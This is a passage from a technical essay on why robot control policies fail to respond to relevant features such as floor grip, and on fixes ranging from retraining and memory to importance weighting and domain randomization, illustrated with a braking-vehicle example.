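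Training may not eliminate a controller's response to irrelevant inputs when there are many of them and few examples. *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (2026) measured this by adding irrelevant inputs to a cloning task while keeping the number of demonstrations at 100. The error in the final position rose from 0.5 to 7.4 as the total number of inputs increased from 8 to 32. A penalty on responses to irrelevant changes kept the error between 0.2 and 0.9. One variant of the penalty did well when the same inputs were relevant in every state but fell short when relevance varied by state, as the relevance of grip does between low and high speed. In reinforcement learning, *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) attributes a similar loss of performance to limited training. A large enough policy could learn to ignore the extra inputs, but with limited training it may give weight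 to inputs that merely correlate with progress through the task.

These results give engineers a reason to discard inputs, but some ways of choosing which inputs to discard would remove grip. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) sorts features by whether the machine can influence them and whether they affect the reward. The difficult features are those that the machine cannot influence but that determine the best action. A method that keeps only what the machine can control will drop them. A method that learns internal values by predicting the next observation will also drop them if they change unpredictably, like wet patches that appear on the floor without a pattern. In the paper's test images, a small patch in one corner determines the rewarded action, while the rest of the image is an elaborate but predictable background. Only the reward can distinguish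 the patch from noise, and the reward cannot show that grip matters if grip varies too little in training to affect it.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied what happens inside networks to features that the task does not require. They trained two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to classify pictures by shape, texture or colour. In the first experiments, the three features were independent, so two of them were useless for any given task. The researchers then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to read each feature from the values in its upper layers. They did the same with untrained networks for comparison.

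The classifier could read a lot of information even from untrained networks, including colour, which it read perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Training on one feature made that feature easier to read, unless accuracy was already at the maximum, and made the others harder to read. Accuracy on those other features still stayed above the 14.3% expected by chance. Learning a task can therefore remove some of what a network already represented, though whether enough remains for a later repair is a separate question.

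### Features that an easier one replaces

Suppose every slippery floor in the simulator is dark and every dry floor is pale. The policy could infer grip from earlier braking, but it can also infer it from the floor's colour. In a building where colour and grip are unrelated, the policy needs the braking history, which it didn't have to learn to use during training.

Hermann and Lampinen reproduced this situation by training networks on data in which two features predicted the label equally well. Colour was much easier to decode from the trained networks than shape when those two were paired, and shape was easier to decode than texture. The less favoured feature was sometimes harder to decode than in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured the features that were easiest to decode before training, so an engineer can get a quick first indication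 of what a network will favour by examining it untrained.

A network can rely more on an easier feature even when that feature is less reliable. In a second set of experiments, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 binary values as inputs. Half of each string carried a feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried one that required a nonlinear calculation. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, but a five-layer network already relied more on the easy one when it matched the label 80% of the time. They measured reliance on each feature by testing with the other made uninformative, so the result concerns the network's behaviour as well as its internal values. They could read the harder feature reliably from the last hidden layer only when the network was using it.

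These were classifiers trained on synthetic data, with only 256 examples in the binary experiment, so the 80% figure is not a threshold for robots. But the result shows we can't assume that a policy will learn a feature just because the feature predicts the right action.

### Whether simple features are safer

If networks favour easy features, one might expect changes in those features to do the most damage. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, found the opposite in a setting where both features matter. They studied outputs of the form f(s) + g(q), where s is a simple feature and q a complex one. Training recovers f more accurately than g because f comes from a smaller class of functions. Let R be the training error of the whole prediction and R_f the part that comes from f, after allowing for the fact that a constant can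 move between f and g unnoticed. Let C be the largest density ratio for the two features together and C_q the largest for q alone. The usual bound on deployment error is CR, and theirs is

2(C·R_f + C_q·R).

With C = 10, C_q = 1, R = 0.01 and R_f = 0.0005, the usual bound is 0.10 and the new one is 0.03. The new bound is lower because a large change in the simple feature multiplies only the small error R_f.

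The researchers tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube to a target. The policy received the cube's mass and the damping of the arm's joints, and learned from 1,000 expert runs in which both varied independently. To decide which feature was simpler, they trained models to predict the arm's next state. The error was 0.081 when only the mass varied and 0.237 when only the damping did, so they called mass the simpler feature. They then widened the range of one feature at a time, and success fell less for mass than for damping.

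The experiment supports the theory but does not establish that simplicity was the cause. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the mass matters only while the arm is touching the cube, whereas damping affects every movement. Damping may therefore have been more relevant to the task. In addition, the reported prediction errors are from the training data, but the paper defines simplicity by the error on new data.

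This is consistent with Hermann and Lampinen because mass and damping varied independently and both affected the correct action, so neither could substitute for the other. Those conditions fail when a dark floor always accompanies low grip. They also fail when grip is constant, since the density ratio is then infinite.

For features with a linear effect, the paper shows that a policy doesn't necessarily fail when the density ratio is infinite. It compares the feature's mean squared distance from its training average in deployment with the same quantity in training. Suppose that half the training runs have a grip μ of 0.8 and half 0.3, while in deployment 1/μ takes every value in between equally often. The density ratio is infinite because most of those values never occurred in training, but the ratio of mean squared distances is only 1/3. At a fixed speed, stopping distance is linear in 1/μ,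 so a linear policy can learn about the floors in between from two well-separated ones. If it trained on only one floor, computing the ratio would require dividing by zero, because the feature never varied in training.

### Several possible worlds

Even a policy that observes everything may not have learned how to use what it observes. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that unambiguously identifies the otter enclosure. With a limited set of training zoos, the robot can learn to read all of their maps perfectly, so reinforcement learning will favour the map. If the robot then reads only 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would have worked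 better.

The map contains the full answer, so the task is a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the observation includes everything needed to choose the best action. But many rules for reading maps fit the training zoos, and they disagree about a new one. For a robot that does not know which rule is true, the otters might as well be hidden. Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP, meaning a partially observable MDP in which the hidden part is whatever the training data left undecided. Let D be the training data and P(M | D) the probability of each possible world M given those data. The expected performance in deployment is the average over those worlds,

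J(π) = E_{M ~ P(M | D)}[J_M(π)],

provided that the prior beliefs about M were sound. This differs from ordinary hidden context, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, models as a fixed parameter of the task. A sensor can reveal such a parameter, but it does not remove the epistemic kind of uncertainty, as in the case of the vehicle with the grip sensor.

The uncertainty changes which policy is best. In the paper's second example, an agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its category until it is right, losing one point for each wrong guess, with a limit of 20 guesses. An agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, learned to give the same answer every time for a given image. This is optimal on the training images, where the first answer is right, but on a new image the agent repeats a wrong first guess 19 times. Suppose an image could belong to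 either of two categories, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that always guesses the likelier one loses 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average, while one that tries the other category after a wrong guess loses 0.2. An agent that can't remember its earlier guesses does best by guessing at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which loses about 0.8 points on average.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the best policy under uncertainty may choose actions that would be wrong in every possible world. Suppose the vehicle is approaching an obstacle at 10 m/s and the floor may have a grip of 0.8 or 0.3. It can brake fully for 0.2 s when the obstacle is still 20 m away, losing 1.6 m/s on the dry floor or 0.6 m/s on the slippery one. The speed lost shows whether it should release the brakes or keep them on. If it had known the grip from the start, it would not have braked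 that early on either floor. Training only on the dry floor does not reward a policy for making this test.

Their method for approximating such behaviour, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), trains four policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels. The samples are drawn with replacement, so each policy misses some levels. LEEP combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action and rescaling the results to add up to 1. During training, a penalty discourages each policy from straying too far from this combined policy. If all four give "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, the combined policy does the same. If one of them reverses the two, both actions have a maximum of 0.9, so the combined policy chooses between them with equal probability. It therefore explores where its members disagree and stays decisive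 elsewhere, which adding the same amount of randomness everywhere would not achieve.

The researchers tested LEEP on Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. They chose four games with large known gaps between training and test scores, trained on 200 levels of each, and tested on the full range of levels. LEEP scored higher than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's test score fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this decline. Training the ensemble without the penalty helped less, as did averaging the four policies instead of taking the maximum.

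Later work on the same benchmark also makes use of this uncertainty. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) concludes that, in some games, teaching a policy to ignore superficial differences cannot remove all of the uncertainty. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses ensembles during training to seek out states where the agent is uncertain, and what the agent learns there may help it in new levels.

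An ensemble helps only if its members' training data differ enough to make them disagree. Resampling 200 varied levels can provide that difference, but if the data are 200 runs at a grip of 0.8, every member trains on the same floor, and all four may agree to brake at 8 m when the grip is 0.3. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies only crudely approximate the full range of possible environments. If a feature never varied in training, the engineer has to add environments in which it does.

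### Extending each range in simulation

The engineer starts with the factors that did not affect the policy's action when she changed them one at a time. She sets each one to the most extreme value plausible at the site, works out the best action there, and compares how much the best action changes with how much the policy's action changes. The results below are for the braking vehicle at 10 m/s, with a policy that always brakes at 8 m.

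| Factor | Training value | Extended value | Change in stopping distance | Change in policy's braking distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 100 kg | 200 kg | 0 m | 0 m | Stops with 1.6 m to spare |
| Downward slope | 0% | 5% | +0.4 m | 0 m | Stops with 1.2 m to spare |
| Grip | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.9 m | 0 m | Stops with 0.7 m to spare |
| Brake delay | 0 s | 0.2 s | +2.0 m | 0 m | Hits the obstacle at 2.4 m/s |
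| Grip | 0.8 | 0.3 | +10.6 m | 0 m | Hits the obstacle at 7.3 m/s |

The policy responds the same way in every row, so only the stopping distance shows which ignored inputs matter. Payload makes no difference as long as the brakes are strong enough to use all the available grip, because a heavier vehicle also presses harder on the floor. The slope and the slightly lower grip are harmless separately, but together they leave only about 0.15 m to spare. Lowering the grip in small steps shows that the policy fails when grip reaches about 0.64.

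Most robots have no formula for the best action, so the engineer can instead run a planner that knows the factor's true value, or train a separate policy at the extended value, and compare its reward with the original policy's in the same situations. Comparing rewards is safer than comparing actions, because several actions may be equally good. *Back on Track* (2026) enlarged each of two disturbances by 50%, one at a time, with 100 runs per condition. Enlarging the configuration disturbance reduced the original policy's success rate to 44.5%, and a planner that adjusted the policy's actions raised it by 18 percentage points on average. This shows that better actions were available, so the low success rate did not simply mean that the task had become impossible. The gain is a lower bound on what the policy was missing, because a better planner might have gained more.

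When the comparison shows that the controller fails to respond to a factor, the engineer can usually find the reason in the training data. If the factor never varied, she needs to vary it. If it varied but the best action never changed, she needs to vary it over a wider range. If another feature predicts it almost perfectly, as floor colour does in the example, she needs runs in which that feature doesn't predict it.

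The check cannot cover a factor that the simulator omits or models wrongly, so some evidence has to come from the site. Even the cautious trial at 5 m/s can provide it if the engineer measures stopping distances as well as counting collisions. The simulator predicts that the vehicle will stop in 1.6 m, but it takes 4.2 m on the slippery floor, so she will know that grip belongs on the list.

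## Deciding whether the fixed model can represent a missing feature

An engineer who finds that her controller does not respond to grip will probably try the easiest repair first, collecting runs on slippery floors and retraining. Retraining changes the model's parameters but not its structure, which consists of its inputs, memory, layers and candidate terms. If that structure cannot carry information about grip from the sensors to the brake command, the new runs will not help. Five faults can block this information.

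| Fault | Test result that reveals it |
|---|---|
| No sensor records the feature | A separate model cannot predict grip from the full sensor record, past readings included |
| A layer discards it | The prediction works from the readings the policy receives, but not from the values the layer passes on |
| The output ignores it | The prediction works from the values that reach the last layer, but changing the grip does not change the action |
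| Only the history reveals it, and the policy has no memory | The prediction works from the last few seconds of readings, but not from the current ones |
| The model lacks the right functional form | With grip among the inputs and plenty of runs on every floor, the error stops falling, and a more flexible model does better on the same data |

To train the separate model, the engineer needs runs with known grip, from either the simulator or measurements of the floor. The model may fail to predict grip just because it is too simple or has too few examples. It may also succeed by using a shortcut such as floor colour, so she should repeat the test on floors where colour and grip are unrelated. A controller can have several faults at once, so she should test again after each repair.

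### Features that no sensor records

If no reading depends on grip, every policy will act the same on the dry and the slippery floor. To be safe on both, the braking vehicle can either brake 17.0 m before every obstacle, more than twice the distance it needs on the dry floor, or keep braking at 8 m and stay below about 6.9 m/s.

Recorded demonstrations can also lack a feature that the controller will observe once deployed. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case, in which the expert acted on context that the recordings omit but the policy has to use.

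For example, a driver takes each load to the left or the right door according to whether its label is red or blue. The recordings don't include the labels, and 70% of the loads in them go left. If 70% of the loads in service are red, and the mix of labels was the same in the recordings, then red must mean left. But if the mix may have changed, the recordings could also come from a site where 30% of the loads were red and red meant right. Both rules fit the data equally well, and a policy that learns the wrong one takes every load to the wrong door.

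Their theorem on catastrophic imitation generalises this example. It assumes that the context does not affect how the machine moves from state to state, and that there are at least as many possible contexts as actions. Under these assumptions, there are two expert policies that we cannot distinguish using the recordings, even if we collect more of the same kind. Each policy is the best possible under one reward function and the worst possible under another.

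Grip is an easier case because it changes how the vehicle slows down, but not what counts as a good stop. The engineer can calculate the grip from the recorded deceleration and add it to the data. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that when rewards do not depend on the context, any policy that visits states and takes actions as often as the expert did is optimal. They state this even for a changed mix of contexts, provided that the recordings include every context found in service, but that claim is too broad as stated. Suppose that the best possible driving earns 1.0 on dry floors and 0.5 on slippery ones, and that 90% of the demonstrations are on slippery floors. The expert's average is 0.55, so a policy that matches the expert's frequencies also earns 0.55, whereas the best policy at a site where 90% of the floors are dry earns 0.95.

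Tennenholtz and colleagues show that a policy can use the demonstrations despite an unknown shift if it can also collect rewards in the real environment. Their method repeatedly resamples the recorded runs to match the current policy's states and actions as closely as possible, and they prove that the method converges to an optimal policy.

### Information that an earlier layer has removed

Let h = φ(x) be everything that one layer passes on from the input x, and let a = g(h) be the action that the later layers compute. If two inputs give the same h, they give the same action whatever g is. In terms of mutual information, with c for the grip,

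I(c; a) ≤ I(c; h) ≤ I(c; x).

If the first layer passes on only speed and distance, an engineer who retrains the later layers on a million slippery runs will still get a policy that compromises between the two floors. This holds only if h includes every path to the output. Many networks have connections that skip layers, so information missing from one layer may reach the output through another path.

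When a network's output does not report a feature, an earlier layer may have removed the information or may still carry it. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) distinguished these two cases in a network small enough to trace completely. The network compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs all 16. The researchers fixed the compression so that two features, A and B, changed the four numbers in exactly opposite directions, then trained the network to stop reporting B. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that an input containing B scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance.

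Across 100 such networks, the suppressed output had an AUROC of 0.505. Resetting a single parameter, the bias of B's output, to its value from before the suppression raised the AUROC to 0.815. With about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. Full recovery was impossible because an input with A at 0.3 and no B gives the same four numbers as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3.

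In a separate comparison of 30 networks, the compression could also change during suppression. The output was then tested with its bias restored, and new models were trained to detect B from the four numbers.

| Detection of B (AUROC) | Compression fixed | Compression also trained |
|---|---|---|
| Output with its bias restored | 0.820 | 0.501 |
| New linear model | 0.867 | 0.511 |
| New model built from decision trees | 0.931 | 0.722 |
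| The same kind of model, with noise added to the four numbers | 0.915 | 0.502 |

The more flexible model could recover B when the linear model could not, but a small amount of noise was enough to prevent this. An engineer who tried only a linear model would have wrongly concluded that B was gone. If a linear test fails, she should try a nonlinear one, and then add noise at the level she expects from the real sensors.

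The experiment also shows how training on other tasks can weaken a feature. After suppressing B, the researchers trained only the 15 other outputs, which reduced B's weight in the compression from 0.2 to 0.0025 because B varied independently of the other features and interfered with their reconstruction. When they set B to zero in every input, its weight stayed at 0.2. If controllers behave the same way, a feature that varied in training without affecting the best action is more likely to disappear than one that never varied. But the networks were tiny, used synthetic, independent features, and had learned to report B before it was suppressed. Restoring B also required a saved copy of the old parameter, which doesn't exist for a feature that a controller never learned to use.

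In robot policies, compression can remove too much or too little. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, built a 48.9-million-parameter policy that reduces each camera image to 48 tokens (short lists of numbers). It succeeded in 97.0% of runs on the LIBERO benchmark, compared with 83.2% when it kept all 256 tokens. Adding a penalty on the information in the 48 tokens reduced success from 95.8% to 33.0% on the LIBERO tasks where the instruction determines the goal. The researchers attribute the drop to the penalty, which they say suppressed the part of the network that selects image details according to the instruction.

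### Features that the network represents but does not use

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four robot policies by keeping the scene the same and changing the object named in the instruction. The new object was always visible and within reach. In simulation, the policies still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the policies behaved similarly on real robots. Yet linear models could almost perfectly identify the newly named object from those two policies' internal values.

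The near-perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the internal values came from the positions that hold the instruction, where the object's name had entered the network. The score shows that the name was still present at those positions, but not that the network had connected it with the right object in the image or passed it to the part that computes actions. In one example, the values for the newly named object still directed attention to the original one.

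The policies still used language to some extent. When the researchers replaced the instruction with a random sentence, the success rate of one policy, π0.5, fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on tasks where the instruction determines the goal. Before fine-tuning, the internal values varied mainly with the named object, but afterwards they varied mainly with the scene. Jiang and colleagues do not claim that this change caused the failures. Finding the cause would require an intervention, such as retraining only the layers that compute the action.

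### When retraining the last layer is enough

If the network already represents the feature, the engineer can freeze the earlier layers and retrain the last one on data where the shortcut fails, such as runs on dark dry floors and pale slippery ones.

Work on image classifiers supports this repair. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reported that retraining the last layer matched or outperformed the best existing methods on standard tests of shortcut learning. A few minutes of retraining on one graphics processor also made large pretrained classifiers rely less on background and texture. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) compared ordinary training with group DRO, which minimises the error on whichever group of examples the model handles worst. After last-layer retraining, networks trained either way did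 about equally well, so group DRO's advantage came mostly from how the last layer weighted the features. *Complexity Matters* (2024) attributes the improvement from retraining to smaller weights on the neurons that carry the shortcut.

These results depend on the earlier layers having learned the useful feature. According to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns that feature only if it predicts the right answer with much less noise than the shortcut does. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) tested a shortcut that was perfectly correlated with the right answer. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, but a network trained without the shortcut reached 87.75%. The last layer's inputs still separated broad categories such as animals and vehicles almost as well as that network's did, so the loss was mainly in finer distinctions.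 This is consistent with Hermann and Lampinen's finding that an easier feature can make an equally predictive one harder to read from a network.

Large pretrained networks are more likely to retain what a robot will need, because they learned from far more varied images and text than any robot dataset contains. But a controller may need more detail than a classifier. Chen and colleagues froze the pretrained visual part of their policy and trained everything after it, a more extensive repair than retraining one layer. Success on LIBERO fell from 97.0% to 77.2%, about the same as the 78.1% they got by training the visual part from random starting values. They also trained a small model to predict the expert's actions from the visual information the policy passes on, and the share of variance it explained fell from 0.81 to 0.24. They used a single random seed and tasks that closely resembled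 the training data, so their result is weak evidence about unfamiliar conditions.

The benefits of freezing are clearer under altered conditions. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes a policy whose visual part and lower language layers stayed frozen during robot pretraining. It succeeded in 82.6% of runs on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the wording, images and physical conditions, compared with 78.9% when nothing was frozen. *MAPS* (2025) found gains of 1–3% on unfamiliar tasks from freezing only the early language layers, but freezing the whole language part left almost no successful runs on another benchmark. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) proposes, as a compromise, giving the policy the outputs of both a frozen visual encoder and a trainable copy.

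Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* that tuning the whole policy beat tuning only the part that generates actions by over 12 points on the training tasks and in unseen scenes. On unseen objects, however, full tuning lost 10.6 points, while the narrower tuning lost only 2.2.

Most of these robot experiments measure overall success rather than recovery of a particular feature, so they don't show whether a controller that ignored grip could learn to use it if only its last layers were retrained. The engineer can find out by training two copies of the controller on the same slippery runs, retraining only the last layers of one and the whole network of the other. If they do equally well, the representation was good enough. If the fully retrained copy does much better, the earlier layers have to change, and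 she should repeat the tests on conditions the old policy handled well.

### Features that only the history reveals

A vehicle travelling at 9.2 m/s may have braked for 0.1 s from 10 m/s on a dry floor or from 9.5 m/s on a slippery one. Its current speed and position don't distinguish the two, but its previous speed does. A policy without memory therefore cannot tell the floors apart from this state, however much it trains on both. Even memory helps little if the vehicle drives into a wet hall at constant speed, because its record contains almost no information about the grip there until it brakes.

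Giving a policy past readings doesn't guarantee that it will use them. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, examined Octo-Small, a robot policy that receives the current camera image and the previous one. They trained linear models to predict the previous scene s_{t−1} from the policy's internal values for the previous image, h. To isolate what only the past could supply, they then subtracted ŝ_{t−1|t}, the prediction of the previous scene from the current image, and tried to predict the remainder:

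A₁ = R²(h → s_{t−1}), A₄ = R²(h → s_{t−1} − ŝ_{t−1|t}).

R² is the share of variance explained. A₁ reached about 0.40, but A₄ never exceeded 0.02 in 81 versions of the test. Nearly everything the policy stored about the previous image was also available from the current one. Two other policies gave similar values of A₄.

Another experiment replaced the internal values for the previous image with those from another episode and measured how much the action changed. In Octo-Small, the replacement changed the action significantly more than usual only when the current image was completely black. Blurring the image or covering part of it made no significant difference. In CronusVLA, which has a different architecture, a black image reduced the effect of the history on the action.

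Liao and Cao link the redundancy to the training data, in which the expert's action depended almost entirely on the current scene. Their tests cover only linear predictions of the previous scene, and they measured proposed actions without running the robots. An engineer can adapt the method to grip by testing whether the stored history improves on a prediction of grip from the current readings. If it doesn't, even a policy with memory needs training runs in which the right action depends on the past.

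### Models without the right form

Suppose the vehicle always approaches at 10 m/s and has a reliable grip sensor. Its stopping distance is 5.1/μ metres, but the engineer has chosen a model that can only fit a straight line in μ. In the training data, 48% of the runs have a grip of 0.8, 48% a grip of 0.5 and 4% a grip of 0.3. Ordinary least squares then gives approximately

18.1 − 14.9μ.

At a grip of 0.3, the fitted line predicts 13.6 m, but the vehicle needs 17.0 m. The error of about 3.3 m is twice the vehicle's 1.6 m safety margin. More runs in the same proportions would produce the same line, even though another line, 22.1 − 21.2μ, is never off by more than about 1.3 m for grips from 0.3 to 0.8. The model is misspecified, as Spencer and colleagues also assume in their Goldilocks and hard regimes.

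Amortila and colleagues prove how bad this choice can be. Let ε be the largest error of the best predictor available to the model, and C the largest density ratio. The best predictor has a squared error of at most ε² in any deployment. Ordinary least squares chooses whichever predictor has the lowest average error on the training data, and its squared error in deployment can reach about

Cε² + C·log(|F|/δ)/n,

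ignoring constant factors. Here n is the number of examples, |F| is the number of predictors the model can choose from, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. With ε = 0.1 and C = 25, the first term is 0.25, while the best predictor's squared error is 0.01.

They show that least squares can really do this badly by constructing a model with just two predictors. Applied to the vehicle, with errors in units of 10 m, the construction works as follows:

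1. The good predictor brakes 1 m late on every floor. Its error is 0.1 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 0.01 in training and in deployment.
2. The bad predictor is exact on dry floors, which make up 96% of the training runs. On slippery floors, the other 4%, it brakes just under 5 m late. Its mean squared error in training is slightly less than 0.04 × 0.5² = 0.01.
3. Least squares therefore chooses the bad predictor.
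4. In deployment every floor is slippery. The density ratio there is 1/0.04 = 25, and the squared error is almost 0.25.

With the good predictor, the policy would have stopped within the 1.6 m margin on every floor, but with the one obtained by least squares, it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s on a floor with a grip of 0.3.

Amortila and colleagues' alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares predictors only where their outputs differ substantially. It chooses the f that minimises

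max over g of (1/n) Σᵢ 1{|f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≥ τ} · [(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²].

The indicator 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and τ is at least 3ε, which is 0.3 here. On dry floors the two predictors differ by only 0.1, so the method ignores those runs. On slippery floors they differ by at least 0.39, and the good predictor has the smaller error. The bad predictor's small gains elsewhere no longer offset its large errors, so the method chooses the good one.

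With enough data, the method's squared error in deployment is at most 17ε², whatever the density ratio. In the example, this bound is 0.17, not much better than 0.25, but it does not increase with C. Lack of data is still a problem because the term that shrinks with n contains C. The researchers also say the method does not appear to be computationally tractable, so it is mainly evidence that the extra error is avoidable.

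### Weighting the training examples

Importance weighting is a more practical option if the engineer knows something about the deployment site. Shimodaira analysed it in 2000 in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. For least squares, it multiplies each example's squared error by its density ratio, w(x), and minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

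If the three grips are equally common at the site, the weights are about 0.69 for the runs at 0.8 and 0.5, and 8.3 for those at 0.3. The straight line becomes 22.2 − 20.6μ, which underestimates the stopping distance by at most 1.0 m on any floor, within the safety margin. The line still cannot fit all three floors exactly, but its largest errors are less dangerous. In the two-predictor example, weighting would also select the good predictor.

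Weighting is much less useful when the model can represent the right relation. With 1/μ as its input, the model would learn the same rule from weighted or unweighted data, given enough of it. Weighting would only make the estimate noisier, because a few examples would count much more than the rest. With the weights above, 10,000 runs give an estimate about as precise as 3,100 equally weighted runs would. The engineer also has to estimate the density ratio, which she can do from sensor readings at the site without knowing the right actions, but only if the readings include grip or something that reveals it.

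Reweighting the training runs cannot make up for missing ones. If no training runs have a grip of 0.3, the fitted straight line passes exactly through the stopping distances at 0.8 and 0.5, whatever positive weights the engineer chooses. At a grip of 0.3, that line predicts 12.7 m, which is 4.2 m too short. To correct the prediction, the engineer needs runs on the slippery floor or a model with the right term, 1/μ.

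## Training in simulation across the conditions that may change

The missing runs on slippery floors are easiest to get in a simulator, where the engineer can change the grip by editing one number. In domain randomization, she trains the policy on many values of grip so that it works with whichever one it encounters. In system identification, she measures the real floor and sets the simulator to match. Many projects combine the two.

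### Randomizing the simulator

Let c stand for all the simulator parameters that the engineer decides to vary, such as grip and brake delay, and let p(c) be the distribution she draws them from. Domain randomization seeks the policy with the highest average reward over that distribution,

J(π) = E_{c ~ p(c)}[J_c(π)],

where J_c(π) is the policy's expected total reward in a world with parameters c. Training repeats a short loop:

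1. Draw c from p(c) and set the simulator to it.
2. Run the policy for one episode, usually with c fixed throughout.
3. Update the policy's parameters using the recorded observations, actions and rewards.

This is the same kind of average over possible worlds that Ghosh and colleagues use for the epistemic POMDP, but here the engineer chooses the probabilities.

Training can teach the policy how to respond to a factor only if that factor varies, and the random draws make it vary. If the simulator draws grip uniformly between 0.3 and 0.8, a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s that always brakes 8 m from the obstacle hits it in about two-thirds of the runs, those with a grip below 0.64, so a policy that ignores grip gets less reward. Random draws also discourage shortcuts. If the simulator places the stripe at a random distance from the obstacle, the policy can no longer get a high reward by always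 braking at the stripe.

How well a policy can handle the varied grip depends on what it observes. Suppose the floor has a grip of either 0.8 (dry) or 0.3 (slippery) and the vehicle has no grip sensor. Ignoring safety margins, a policy that receives only its current speed and distance has to brake as if every floor were slippery. It starts braking 17.0 m from the obstacle and takes 3.4 s to stop on either floor. A policy that also received the grip would cover the same 17.0 m on the dry floor in 2.3 s. A policy with memory can get close to that time without a sensor by testing its brakes for 0.2 s at 17.0 m. If the floor is dry, it then releases the brakes until it needs them again, taking 2.5 s in all. Without a grip sensor, a dry stop therefore takes 1.1 s longer if the policy has no memory and 0.2 s longer if it does.

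### An early test on a real arm

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained policies to push a puck to a target on a table, then ran them on a real seven-joint arm without further training. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment (from a quarter to four times its nominal value), the damping of each joint (from 0.2 to 20 times) and the puck's friction coefficient (from 0.1 to 5). They also varied the table height, the controller gains, the time between actions and the sensor noise. They did little to calibrate the simulator, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently when given the same commands. Each policy needed about 100 million simulated steps, which took eight hours on a 100-core cluster.

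The main policy had an LSTM, a network layer that keeps a running summary of past inputs. During training, a second network, the critic, received the true simulator parameters and estimated how good each action was. The policy never received these parameters, so it could run on the real arm, where nobody knew their values.

| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
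|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, randomized training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Last eight states and actions, randomized training | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Current state only, randomized training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Current state only, no randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization almost certainly helped, with 8 successes in 12 trials against none in 10 without it. The evidence that memory helped is weaker, because the difference between 25 successes in 28 trials and 14 in 20 could easily be chance.

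Peng and colleagues also retrained the LSTM policy with one factor at a time held constant. Success on the real robot fell to 64% with fixed segment masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between actions and 25% without sensor noise. Timing and noise appear to have mattered at least as much as friction, which an engineer considering the physics of pushing would probably have put first.

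### When randomization transfers without real data

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove conditions under which a policy trained in randomized simulations works in the real world without any real training data. They bound how much less reward it gets on the real system than the best policy for that system would. In the simplest case, the real system is one of M equally likely simulated worlds, and training finds the history-dependent policy with the highest average reward across them.

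The core of the proof is short. Suppose that some policy can work out which world it is in and then act well, so that its shortfall is at most C in every world. The randomized policy has the highest average reward, so its average shortfall is also at most C. No shortfall is negative. Even if all of it fell in the real world, it would therefore be at most

M × C.

In the braking example, testing the brakes adds at most 0.2 s. If the reward counts time and heavily penalises collisions, and the two floors are equally common in training, the randomized policy loses reward equivalent to at most 0.4 s per stop on either floor.

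Chen and colleagues then construct policies that identify the world while acting in it. For a run of H steps, they get a bound on the shortfall of about

D√(M³H log(MH)),

where D is the longest expected time the machine needs to get from one state to another by the fastest route. Because this grows more slowly than H, the loss per step approaches zero as runs get longer. If any two worlds respond noticeably differently to at least one action in some state, the bound grows only with the cube of log H. A policy without memory can't identify the world, and in the worst case it keeps losing reward at the same rate throughout the run, just as the vehicle without memory loses 1.1 s at every dry stop.

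The guarantee requires D to be finite, so the machine must be able to recover from every state. Without that condition, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H. A vehicle can't recover from a collision that disables it, so the theorem doesn't cover the failure that matters most here. To learn the grip by testing its brakes, a policy must test them while it still has room to stop.

### Many parameters and rare conditions

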